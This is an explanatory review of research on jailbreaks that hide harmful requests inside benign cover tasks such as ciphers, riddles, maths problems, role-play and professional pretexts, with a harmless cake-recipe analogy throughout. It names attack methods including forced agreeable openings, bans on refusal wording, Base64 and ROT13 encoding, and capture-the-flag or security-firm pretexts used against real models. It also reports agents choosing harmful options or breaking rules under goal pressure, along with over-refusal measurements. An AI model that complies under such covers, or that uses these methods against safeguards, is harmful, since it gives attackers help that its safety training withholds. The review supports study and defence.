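# Benign subtasks as cover for harmful requests in reasoning models

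## Refusal, reasoning models and cover tasks

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway. In many jailbreaks, the user puts the harmful request inside a harmless-looking cover task, such as a puzzle, a mathematics problem, a role-play or a decoding exercise, and the model does the task without refusing.

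A model that complies with a harmful request under the cover of a benign subtask will usually refuse the same request when it stands alone, so it is able to refuse but doesn't do so under the cover. Researchers have several explanations for this, which call for different fixes. The failure is more puzzling in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning gives them room to work out what a request is for. Researchers disagree about whether the extra room helps, though one would expect it to.

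### How a model learns to refuse

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) distinguish three training objectives: language modelling, instruction following and safety. In language modelling, which comes first, the model gains most of its knowledge and skill by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it to do what a user asks rather than merely continue the text, using instructions paired with good responses and ratings of its own responses by people or other models. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with good ratings for refusals and bad ratings for harmful help.

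*Base LLMs refuse too* found that the small, older models it examined refused some harmful requests even before safety training. They refused 48% of harmful requests after pretraining alone and 90% after chat training. They refused 3% of harmless requests at both stages.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's earlier training divided prompts into safe ones to answer in full and unsafe ones to refuse. They think this is brittle because the decision depends so heavily on the intent that the wording suggests. In their example, two prompts ask for exactly the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but one reads like an engineering calculation and the other like a request for instructions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave the figures for the first and refused the second. Rephrasing the request was enough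 to change the response, without a puzzle or a role, which makes this about the smallest cover task possible.

For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of training from the prompt to the output. One grader gives each response a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale, and the reward is r = h × s. A clear violation has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A refusal that points the user to something useful can still get a fairly high reward. In principle, this should make cover tasks matter less, since a harmful answer loses its reward whatever task surrounded the request.

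### Reasoning traces and effort

A model generates each token from the prompt, including any standing instructions and earlier conversation, and the text it has produced so far. A refusal must depend on the same text, because the model has no direct access to who is typing or what happens to its answer.

An ordinary chat model begins its answer with its first output token, and whether it refuses is more or less settled there. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, then its final answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the trace affects refusal. They had four open models write five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers varied far less within one trace than across all the traces for a prompt, whereas the variation would have been the same if the outcome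 were fixed before the trace began. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, so the outcome was nearly certain once the trace was written.

They also looked at where in the trace the outcome settles, using prompts for which different traces led to different results. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome often settled after one sentence, and of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to steady refusal and the other to steady help. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually. In both models, the answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt, and a cover task changes the trace, for example by adding two pages of puzzle-solving.

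Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three trained levels, low, medium and high, with longer average traces at higher levels. Higher effort also costs more. On easy tasks that every level solved, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Users therefore have good reason to lower the setting, and at the lowest level there may be hardly any trace left. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test with mathematics, reasoning, spatial and visual problems, recorded an average of 14 reasoning tokens, perhaps ten words, for GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort. A written check of the request will rarely fit in that space, so refusal at that setting probably works much as it does in a chat model.

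*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) points out that reasoning effort is not the same as trace length. Both the effort setting and the task affect how long the trace is.

### Cover tasks

In a plain harmful request, the harmful help is the whole task. A cover task adds other work with its own standard of success, such as solving a riddle, speaking in character or getting a sum right. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines jailbreaks in a way that fits cover tasks well. An attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P). The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P alone, because T(P) may look nothing like P. Cover tasks are the transformations that give the model other work to do. A string of nonsense characters found by automated search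 can also be a jailbreak, but it isn't a cover because it adds no such work.

The main kinds, several of which appear in the review by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, are these:

- Decoding exercises and riddles replace the telling words with a cipher, a word game or a clue, and the model has to recover them before it can do the rest.
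- Mathematics problems restate the request in symbols or quantities, so that a full solution contains the harmful content.
- Roles and stories supply a character or a scene in which the harmful content would come naturally, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a sharp drop in refusals from such framing in all four open models it tested.
- Long puzzles stand in front of the request and need have nothing to do with it.
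- Fragments break the request into parts that look harmless one by one, and the answers add up to the whole.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that developers have trained a model to refuse cake recipes. A user asks for a sponge cake recipe and the model declines. The user then sets an arithmetic exercise about a baker who mixes flour, sugar, butter and eggs in fixed proportions to fill a tin of a certain size. The model has to work out the weight of each ingredient and the baking time. The exercise doesn't contain the word "recipe", but a correct solution is still a sponge cake recipe.

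### When refusing pays

A simple example from decision theory helps distinguish the explanations. Nobody has shown that language models compute the quantities in it, and the loss values are invented for illustration.

Let p be the estimated probability that helping does harm, H the cost of giving harmful help, and B the cost of refusing a request that was in fact harmless. Helping has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Refusal is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

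p > B / (B + H).

With H = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.10. If B rises to 4 and H stays the same, the threshold rises to 4/13, or about 0.31. The model would then help with a request with p = 0.2 that it would have refused before, even though the estimate of harm is the same.

A cover task could interfere with this in four ways. It could raise the threshold, because refusing the baker's exercise also means leaving a legitimate piece of arithmetic undone, which increases B. This is roughly the idea of competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions and training to refuse favor opposite responses to the same prompt. It could lower the estimate p, as it would under mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. It could weaken the check that produces the estimate, as in the proposed mechanism of refusal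 dilution, where the refusal signal fades as harmless text or reasoning grows longer. Or it could break the link between check and action, so that the model helps even when p is well above the threshold.

All of these lead to the same output, a cake recipe, so counting successful attacks can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time, or measurements inside the model.

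### Attack success rate and its judges

Most of the evidence still consists of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, either a person or a model, finds that the tested model gave the harmful help. The requests usually come from a public collection. AdvBench, from 2023, has so many near-duplicates that researchers often use a reduced set of 50 requests. HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 requests in its test set, sorted by subject and by type. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, provides a shared framework for comparing attacks.

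A collection of prompts can be unsuitable for testing attacks because its requests aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts from another research group and found questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of that set without any attack.

Judges are the bigger problem, and with cover tasks they can count harmless work as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers to the original request, and unclear cases, such as a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when the request was about a bomb. Cover tasks produce many unclear cases because they give the model something harmless to do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small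 open models and scored them with three different judges. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases gave it a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight. A model applying a written rubric gave it 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the responses from one of the models, 31 had completed a task without giving harmful help, by simply translating the request back into English.

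Which judge is stricter depends on the task. The trained classifier scored translation higher than the rubric did, but it scored an attack built on nested stories at zero, compared with 37.3% under the rubric. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which judge erred, and the stricter one isn't necessarily right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 such labels on responses to HarmBench requests. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, automated judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on another's. This is alarming, but less so than it looks, because the labellers only saw responses that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to doubtful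 cases, which include many responses to cover tasks.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of the damage. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The effect is worst when real successes are rare. If a judge recognizes 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes, a true rate of 5% is measured as 14%.

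Evaluating a reasoning model also requires choosing what the judge reads. Most benchmarks score only the final answer. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also splits the reasoning trace into small steps and labels them, since a trace can contain the harmful content even when the final answer is safe. The usual definition counts such a case as a successful refusal, although a user who can read the trace still gets the harmful content.

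### Tuned attacks and fixed prompts

A success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, so it can rise sharply with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For q = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, and found that the paper's method had 392 responses to choose from for each request while the rival had one. They also gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, the plain requests from another study 50 times each, with no attack, at a setting that makes output very random. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests.

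Attacks tuned to each target add a further difficulty. A tuned attack rewrites its prompt in response to what the target model does, often with a judge steering the search. Its success rate estimates how often an adversary with that budget can find some wording that works. A fixed prompt goes unchanged to every model, and its rate estimates how often that one wording works. These are answers to different questions. A tuned attack also sends different prompts to different models, so a gap between two models may reflect the search as much as the models. Nguyen and colleagues saw how fragile such rankings are. On one model, an attack that kept rewriting its prompt, with up to 25 responses per request, beat a single-response story attack by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five responses, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. (The rewriting attack lost some of its starting points in the change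 as well as some of its tries, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.)

Tuned attacks are a better guide to what a determined adversary can achieve. Fixed prompts are more useful for working out why covers succeed, because an experimenter can remove or lengthen the cover without changing the rest of the prompt.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, reveals the problem with such a model. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), which generates prompts that trigger over-refusal, starts from the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The cake model would make the same mistake if it refused to explain the phrase "a piece of cake". Defences against cover tasks run this risk more than most, because puzzles, stories and arithmetic exercises are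 almost always harmless. A model that learned to distrust the exercise about the baker could also refuse every harmless sum about a bakery.

In the decision scheme, lowering the threshold reduces harmful help but increases over-refusal. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in June 2026: Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, but also over-refuses more. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the opposite pattern. That model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful single-message requests, against 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and refused 0.06% of harmless ones, against 0.71%. This does not appear to be a general shift towards leniency, because nearly all of the lost safety came from a single category, illegal and controlled substances, where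 Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

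## When finishing the task competes with refusing

Once a model has started on the baker's exercise, most of its training favors finishing it, even though its safety training favors refusing. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that many jailbreaks work by exploiting competing objectives like these.

### The account from 2023

Their simplest example is a prompt that asks the model to begin with a short, cheerful phrase and then answer a harmful request. Wei and colleagues think this works in two steps. The model first accepts the instruction about the opening, because the instruction is harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from the phrase it has just written. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so refusing at that point goes against what the model learned in pretraining. If the cake model has begun with a line about how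 much it loves baking, a recipe is a far more likely continuation than an apology.

Another of their attacks sets wording rules that forbid common refusal phrases. A model following these rules is less likely to begin with a refusal phrase, and once it has started answering, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

More safety training of the same kind may not remove the conflict, because the training objective contains both sides of it. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4. Its objective was roughly

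reward − β × KL + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β and γ are weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting model refuses 30% of the time at the beginning of an answer but only 0.1% of the time after a cheerful opening. Raising the rate to 90% costs a KL penalty of about 0.8 in the first case and about 5.9 in the second. A refusal in the middle of a task is much more expensive to train, and a larger model with the same objective would face the same price.

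Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the leading models of spring 2023, on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They tried 30 prompt formats, including the plain request, and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows the share of requests that got harmful help under some of the formats.

| Format | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
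|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Cheerful opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| A popular role-play | 75% | 0% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

GPT-4 gave harmful help on seven requests after the cheerful opening and on two after a neutral greeting. The account predicts this drop, but it could be due to chance. The rules on wording give firmer evidence, with eight requests against none. Claude v1.3 never gave harmful help after the cheerful opening, so at least one of the two steps failed for that model. The combination did best, but it also encoded the request, so part of its success may come from mismatched generalization.

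At least one format worked for each of the 32 requests on each model. GPT-4 wrote a further 317 requests, and at least one of the three best formats worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Those figures are now out of date. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the leading models resisted attacks on the standard collections of harmful requests so well that their scores were close to the maximum. The proposed mechanism has held up better than the particular prompts, and researchers can now test it inside open models, which Wei and colleagues could not do with GPT-4 or Claude.

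### The pull of an accepted opening

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested the second step by itself. Some interfaces let a developer write the first words of the model's reply. Kwon used this to force an agreeable opening, so the model didn't have to accept an instruction first and only had to continue the reply. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%.

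A probe trained to recognize harmful requests gave an average score of 0.975 to harmful requests that the model went on to help with, and 0.055 to harmless ones. The probe read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the forced words, so the attack couldn't have changed the scores. The result shows that the model strongly represented these requests as harmful and helped anyway.

Kwon also tried a weaker opening, under which the model refused 41 of 70 requests and helped with 29. Here the strength of the harm reading did predict which requests it refused, though only moderately (0.63 to 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's tendency to finish the task seems to compete with its tendency to refuse, and to outweigh it under the full-strength opening.

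The tendency to continue seems to have little to do with safety training. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening, harmful content in a model without safety training fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The forced opening therefore works mainly because language models continue text in keeping with what came before. This supports what Wei and colleagues wrote about pretraining, but it makes the "competition" more like a habit of continuing than a weighing of goals.

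The main experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Larger models resisted somewhat better, but refusals still fell to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 15% in a 14-billion-parameter one. None of these experiments involved a reasoning trace. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a single opening sentence of a trace could determine the outcome in a small reasoning model, which suggests that the same tendency to continue can develop within a trace.

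### A higher threshold with the same estimate

In the decision scheme, a model refuses when p > B / (B + H). The earlier example let a cover task raise B, the cost of refusing a harmless request. But breaking off an accepted task has a cost even if the request really was harmful, because the task remains unfinished either way. Call this cost T. Refusing now costs (1 − p)B + T, and it is cheaper than helping when

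p > (B + T) / (B + H).

With H = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.10 when there is no task to break off and 0.40 when T = 3, while p stays the same. If T is greater than H, the threshold is above 1 and the model helps even when harm is certain. The simpler formula can't produce that result because it assigns no loss to refusing when harm is certain.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a similar model, in which each request has several kinds of reward and penalty. The goal of the request fixes their values, and the framing changes only how much weight each one gets. As an invented example, suppose a cake recipe scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for safety. If each weight is 0.5, the total is −1 and the language model refuses. If the framing changes the weights to 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for safety, the total is +0.6 and it helps.

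### Roles and stories

Role-play is a natural place to look for competing objectives, because a model that breaks character to refuse spoils the story. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a higher rate than with GPT-4. Claude v1.3 resisted it completely, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained that model against harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same roles. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format itself, which lowered its threshold for refusing role-plays without improving its estimate of harm.

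*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* studied role-plays that left the harmful request in plain view. It divided each one into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions that gave the task, its rules and the form of the answer, then tested all eight combinations. Adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised harmful help by an average of 53.7 percentage points, while adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4. The persona, which gets most of the attention in popular accounts of these jailbreaks, had the smallest effect, raising harmful help by 12.4 points when added to both. These results fit the competing-objectives explanation, since the closing instructions carry most of the task's demands, but the experiment didn't test the parts of those instructions separately.

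The same study compared internal states for harmful requests with those for matched harmless ones. In late layers, when a role-play had overturned a refusal, the difference kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the words of the request but only 9% to 14% where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength where the answer begins. The harm was still detectable in the model's internal states at the request but had less influence on how the answer started. A raised threshold would produce roughly this pattern, but a broken link between check and action would produce much the same one.

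Results for other jailbreaks are more mixed. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the model's internal signal for refusal, but the signal for harmfulness stayed high for some of them. One signal can change without the other because they correspond to different directions in the model's activations. *HARC* (2026) found that these directions diverge most in the late layers in one Llama model.

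In *Narrative Paradoxes in LLM Inference*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that when a malicious character in a story does a harmless job, the model's internal states in middle and late layers are closer to those for harmless prompts than to those for prompts it refuses. The reason is unclear because their measure, built from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, mixes how harmful a request looks with how strongly the model tends to refuse it. A low score could mean a lower p, a higher threshold or both.

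Giving a model a role could also lead it to comply without much competition from the task. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal state was from that of its default helpful character. In one conversation, a prompt cast Qwen 3 32B as a broker of inside information, and its state moved far from the default. When the researchers limited that movement, the model still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. In the decision scheme, a smaller H describes a character who doesn't mind doing harm better than a larger T does. With B = 1 and T = 0, lowering H from 9 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.25. The estimate p stays the same here too, so evidence for a higher threshold isn't necessarily evidence for competing objectives.

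Causes are harder to assign when several techniques appear together. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combining techniques raised the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% (one of seven harm categories) to 71.4% (five of seven). They attribute the increase to mismatched generalization and to overload of the model's safety reasoning. The competing-objectives explanation would also predict this increase, because each added instruction is another task that a refusal leaves undone.

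### Keeping the harm in plain sight

A disguise works by lowering p. To separate the effect of competition from that of disguise, an experiment should state the harm openly and change only the value or the demands of the task.

Simhi and colleagues tested a similar conflict in ManagerBench, although they weren't studying jailbreaks. A model acts as a manager with a goal and chooses between an option that meets the goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. The scenario states how many people the first option would harm and how large the benefit would be. When asked separately which option was more harmful, the models gave ratings similar to those of human volunteers, but many still chose the harmful option. The small model Qwen3-8B gave the harmful options the highest harm ratings of any model tested but avoided them only 7% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 gave them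 the lowest ratings and avoided them 96% of the time. A failure to recognize harm therefore doesn't explain the difference between these two models.

Changing the stakes affected at least some models as the decision scheme would suggest. When the share of people harmed rose from 5% to 15%, every model became more cautious. When the benefit rose from 10% to 50% and the harm stayed fixed, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models chose the harmful option more often, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Telling the models to put the goal above everything else had a much larger effect. The rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to less than 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 87% to 76% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

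This is the best evidence here that a task can override a harm that the model recognizes, but it is incomplete. The researchers asked for the harm ratings in a separate question, without the added instruction. The ratings therefore show that the models could recognize the harm, but they may not have done so while choosing. The models also had to pick one of the two options, and a refusal to pick counted as a failure.

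*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in simulated markets with a target that either stayed steady or kept rising. The two versions of the experiment were otherwise identical. In one market, agents with a steady target never broke the rules. With a rising target, violations began only when permitted trades could no longer meet it, and seven of eight models then went from full compliance to violations in 90% to 100% of decisions within a single phase. A threshold would produce such a jump, but because the target rose in steps, a model that responded gradually to pressure might also have seemed to change suddenly.

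For refusals proper, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They analysed the results with signal detection theory. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and f the share of harmless ones, and let z convert each share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

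d′ = z(a) − z(f) and c = −½[z(a) + z(f)].

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

The average c was 0.553 with system prompts that put answering first and 0.302 with those that put refusing first, and all 13 models had a higher c with the answering-first prompts. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. For a model with a d′ of about 2.37, which is typical of these results, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. The three newest commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open models.

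For cover tasks, which Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test, c may reflect the model's estimates of harm as well as its threshold, and d′ may miss a change in those estimates. A cover that made every request look less harmful by the same amount would change c and leave d′ the same, because lowering all the estimates has the same effect on refusals as raising the threshold. Signal detection can show that a model has become less willing to refuse, but showing why requires a separate measure of p.

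Sometimes a change of wording affects both at once. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) compared matched versions of requests for help with misconduct. Stating the facts that the user wanted to hide raised refusals from 49% to 65%, which looks like the effect of removing a disguise. The largest change came from replacing a request to do something with a question about whether doing it would be acceptable. Competing objectives could explain this, since "no" fully answers such a question and leaves no task unfinished. But the question also directs attention to the ethics of the act, so it may raise p.

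*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that some agents behaved worse under performance incentives than under explicit orders to reach the same result. *Competing objectives* might suggest the opposite, that a direct order has more force than a vague incentive. The paper suggests that an order makes the conflict with safety obvious, whereas an incentive lets the agent treat a safety rule as an obstacle to good performance. If that is right, a stronger demand can make an agent less likely to comply because the harm is easier to see.

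### Professional pretexts in real attacks

Attackers also use roles and training exercises in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. The operators told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent.

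Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a similar case that month. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini for help finding weaknesses in a compromised system, and the model declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a training competition in which people break into systems set up for that purpose. This time Gemini provided useful information. The attacker later used the same pretext for other work.

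Google's case is closer to an experiment than Anthropic's, because the model refused before the pretext and helped after it, but it doesn't isolate competing objectives. Most people who mention a training exercise are probably telling the truth, so the claim gives the model a reason to lower p. It also gives the model a stronger reason not to refuse, since refusing would let down a real student or tester. Anthropic's case is further complicated because no single task may have revealed the overall purpose.

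Reports like these show that skilled attackers find such pretexts worth using and that models sometimes act on claims they can't check. They don't show how often a pretext works, because companies describe only some of the cases they detect and don't count failed attempts. They also don't compare the same request under several framings, so they can't show which part of the framing made the difference.

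A professional pretext does not always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt claimed to come from a lawyer or a supreme court. In the English category that drew the most refusals, a Llama model refused 11 or 12 of 200 requests with the lawyer's introduction, depending on its wording, and 15 or 16 with the court's. Both rates were far higher than with no introduction. Perhaps the mention of a court made the requests look more serious. A pretext meant to discourage refusal can evidently also raise a model's estimate of harm, and in these models the second effect may have been larger.

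## Decoding and mathematics tasks outside the reach of safety training

A professional pretext leaves the request in plain words, but a user can also change the request's form by writing it in a code or turning it into a mathematics problem. Suppose the cake model's safety training used recipe requests in ordinary English. The model learned to read Morse code during pretraining, but no training example paired Morse code with a refusal. If a user writes in Morse to ask for a sponge cake recipe, the model may decode the message and answer it like any other.

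Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas where it has never learned to refuse. Shida and colleagues add that safety training tends to overfit its smaller set of examples, so the model learns to refuse requests resembling those examples rather than harmful requests in general. In the decision scheme, the estimate of harm, p, drops while the threshold stays the same. With a threshold of 0.10, the model might put p at 0.9 for a request in plain English and refuse, but put it at 0.05 for the same request in code and help.

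### Early evidence from a common encoding

The main example from 2023 was Base64, a standard way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 11 of 32 requests written in Base64, compared with one when they were in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful help on only one of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the text.

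Wei and colleagues therefore expected larger models to have new weaknesses as well as new abilities. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, and they guessed that a successor might. A year later, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that GPT-4o decoded 98% of requests in ROT13 and gave harmful help on 24%.

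The 11 successes with Base64 came from prompts that also asked for the answer in Base64, which makes the result less clear-cut. GPT-4 gave harmful help on three requests when only the request was in Base64, and on two when only the answer was. Neither number is reliably different from one. Safety training presumably contained no refusals written in Base64 either, so encoding both the request and the answer may have taken the model further from its training examples than encoding the request alone.

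Prompts without code can also fall outside safety training. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests, first as ordinary questions and then as multiple-choice and judgement tasks, where the model had to pick the better of two answers or say whether an answer was safe. Most models did worse on these tasks than on the ordinary questions, although the harm was not disguised. Mou and colleagues suggest that safety training targets open-ended answers and carries over poorly to other kinds of task. However, picking a harmful answer is a milder failure than writing one, and some of the errors may just reflect weak skill at multiple-choice questions.

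### Task-in-prompt attacks

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, gave a general definition of attacks that hide part of a request inside a task. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a model produces output y for input x. Let S be the set of unsafe outputs and U the set of unsafe prompts, and suppose that the model nearly always handles those prompts safely:

P(y ∈ S | u) < ε for every u in U,

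where ε is a small number. An encoding E turns an unsafe prompt u into a text E(u) that lies outside U. The attacker puts task instructions t in front of it, which gives the prompt x* = t + E(u). The attack succeeds if

P(y ∈ S | x*) > ε.

In the cake example, E might replace the word "cake" with a riddle, and t would tell the model to solve the riddle and use the answer in the rest of the prompt. The last condition is easy to meet, since an attack that works twice in a hundred attempts counts as a success if ε is 0.01. The definition also assumes that the encoded text lies outside the set of prompts that the model handles safely, so it describes a gap in safety training without explaining how the gap arises.

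The definition came from a disagreement about an earlier attack, ArtPrompt, which drew the word that would give away the harmful request as a picture made of typed characters. Its inventors thought it worked because models read text for meaning, not shape. Berezin and colleagues replaced the picture with other encodings and got higher success rates, so the picture can't have been essential.

The benchmark combines ten encodings, four goals and three levels of difficulty into 120 prompts. The encodings include simple ciphers, Morse code, Base64, riddles and short Python programs. The goals are counterfeiting money, pirating a film, self-harm and writing a toxic message. The hardest prompts give no help with decoding, the middle ones explain the method, and the easiest reveal the hidden word. The six models tested, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral-Nemo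 and Phi-3.5-mini. Llama 3.1 70B also served as the judge, and a manual check of 100 of its labels found 92 correct.

Direct requests for the same four things never succeeded in 100 runs each. With the tasks, every model gave harmful help at least some of the time. Across the models, riddles and Python programs tended to succeed most often and simple letter ciphers least often. On GPT-4o, riddles succeeded 47% of the time, compared with an average of 27% for all ten encodings. Berezin and colleagues think riddles succeed more often because they convey the word indirectly, without explicit decoding steps.

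Disguise doesn't explain the results at the easiest level, where the hidden word appears in the prompt in plain English. GPT-4o still gave harmful help 18% of the time at that level, and Mistral-Nemo 58%. Either the prompt's unusual form took it outside safety training, or the task competed with refusal, as the competing-objectives account describes. Berezin and colleagues suggest replacing the encoded word with random characters to measure how much the rest of the prompt reveals, but they didn't run that test.

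They also compared their attacks with others on the requests in JailbreakBench, apparently allowing several attempts at each. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 3% of the plain requests, 86% of those with a word hidden in Python, and 82% of those reworded only grammatically, with no encoding. Any model can read such a rewording, so its success points to narrow safety training more than to the difficulty of decoding.

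Wei and colleagues concluded from cases like these that safeguards need to be as capable as the models they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Berezin and colleagues' results support this conclusion. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts for harm, flagged 98% of the plain requests but only 7% of the Python versions.

### Attributing the request to a third party

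Berezin and colleagues ran each task in two versions, one asking for the harmful content directly and the other asking what a third party would say. For the cake model, the first version would ask for a recipe, and the second would ask what a pastry chef would tell an apprentice.

In the five smaller or open models, the third-party version raised the average success rate from 20% to 47%, and each model's rate more than doubled. GPT-4o's average stayed at 27%, but its rate fell from 30% to 7% for counterfeiting and from 38% to 26% for piracy, and rose from 4% to 22% for self-harm and from 36% to 55% for toxic messages. Llama 3.2's rates moved in the same directions as GPT-4o's on all four goals, although its average rose.

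Berezin and colleagues suggest that the rates were lower because developers had seen many jailbreaks that speak through a character and had trained newer models against them. This is plausible, and Claude v1.3 similarly refused role-plays across the board. But it doesn't explain why the same framing made the same models more willing to help with the other two goals. Each goal had only one underlying request, so the difference may come from how those requests were worded rather than from the kind of harm.

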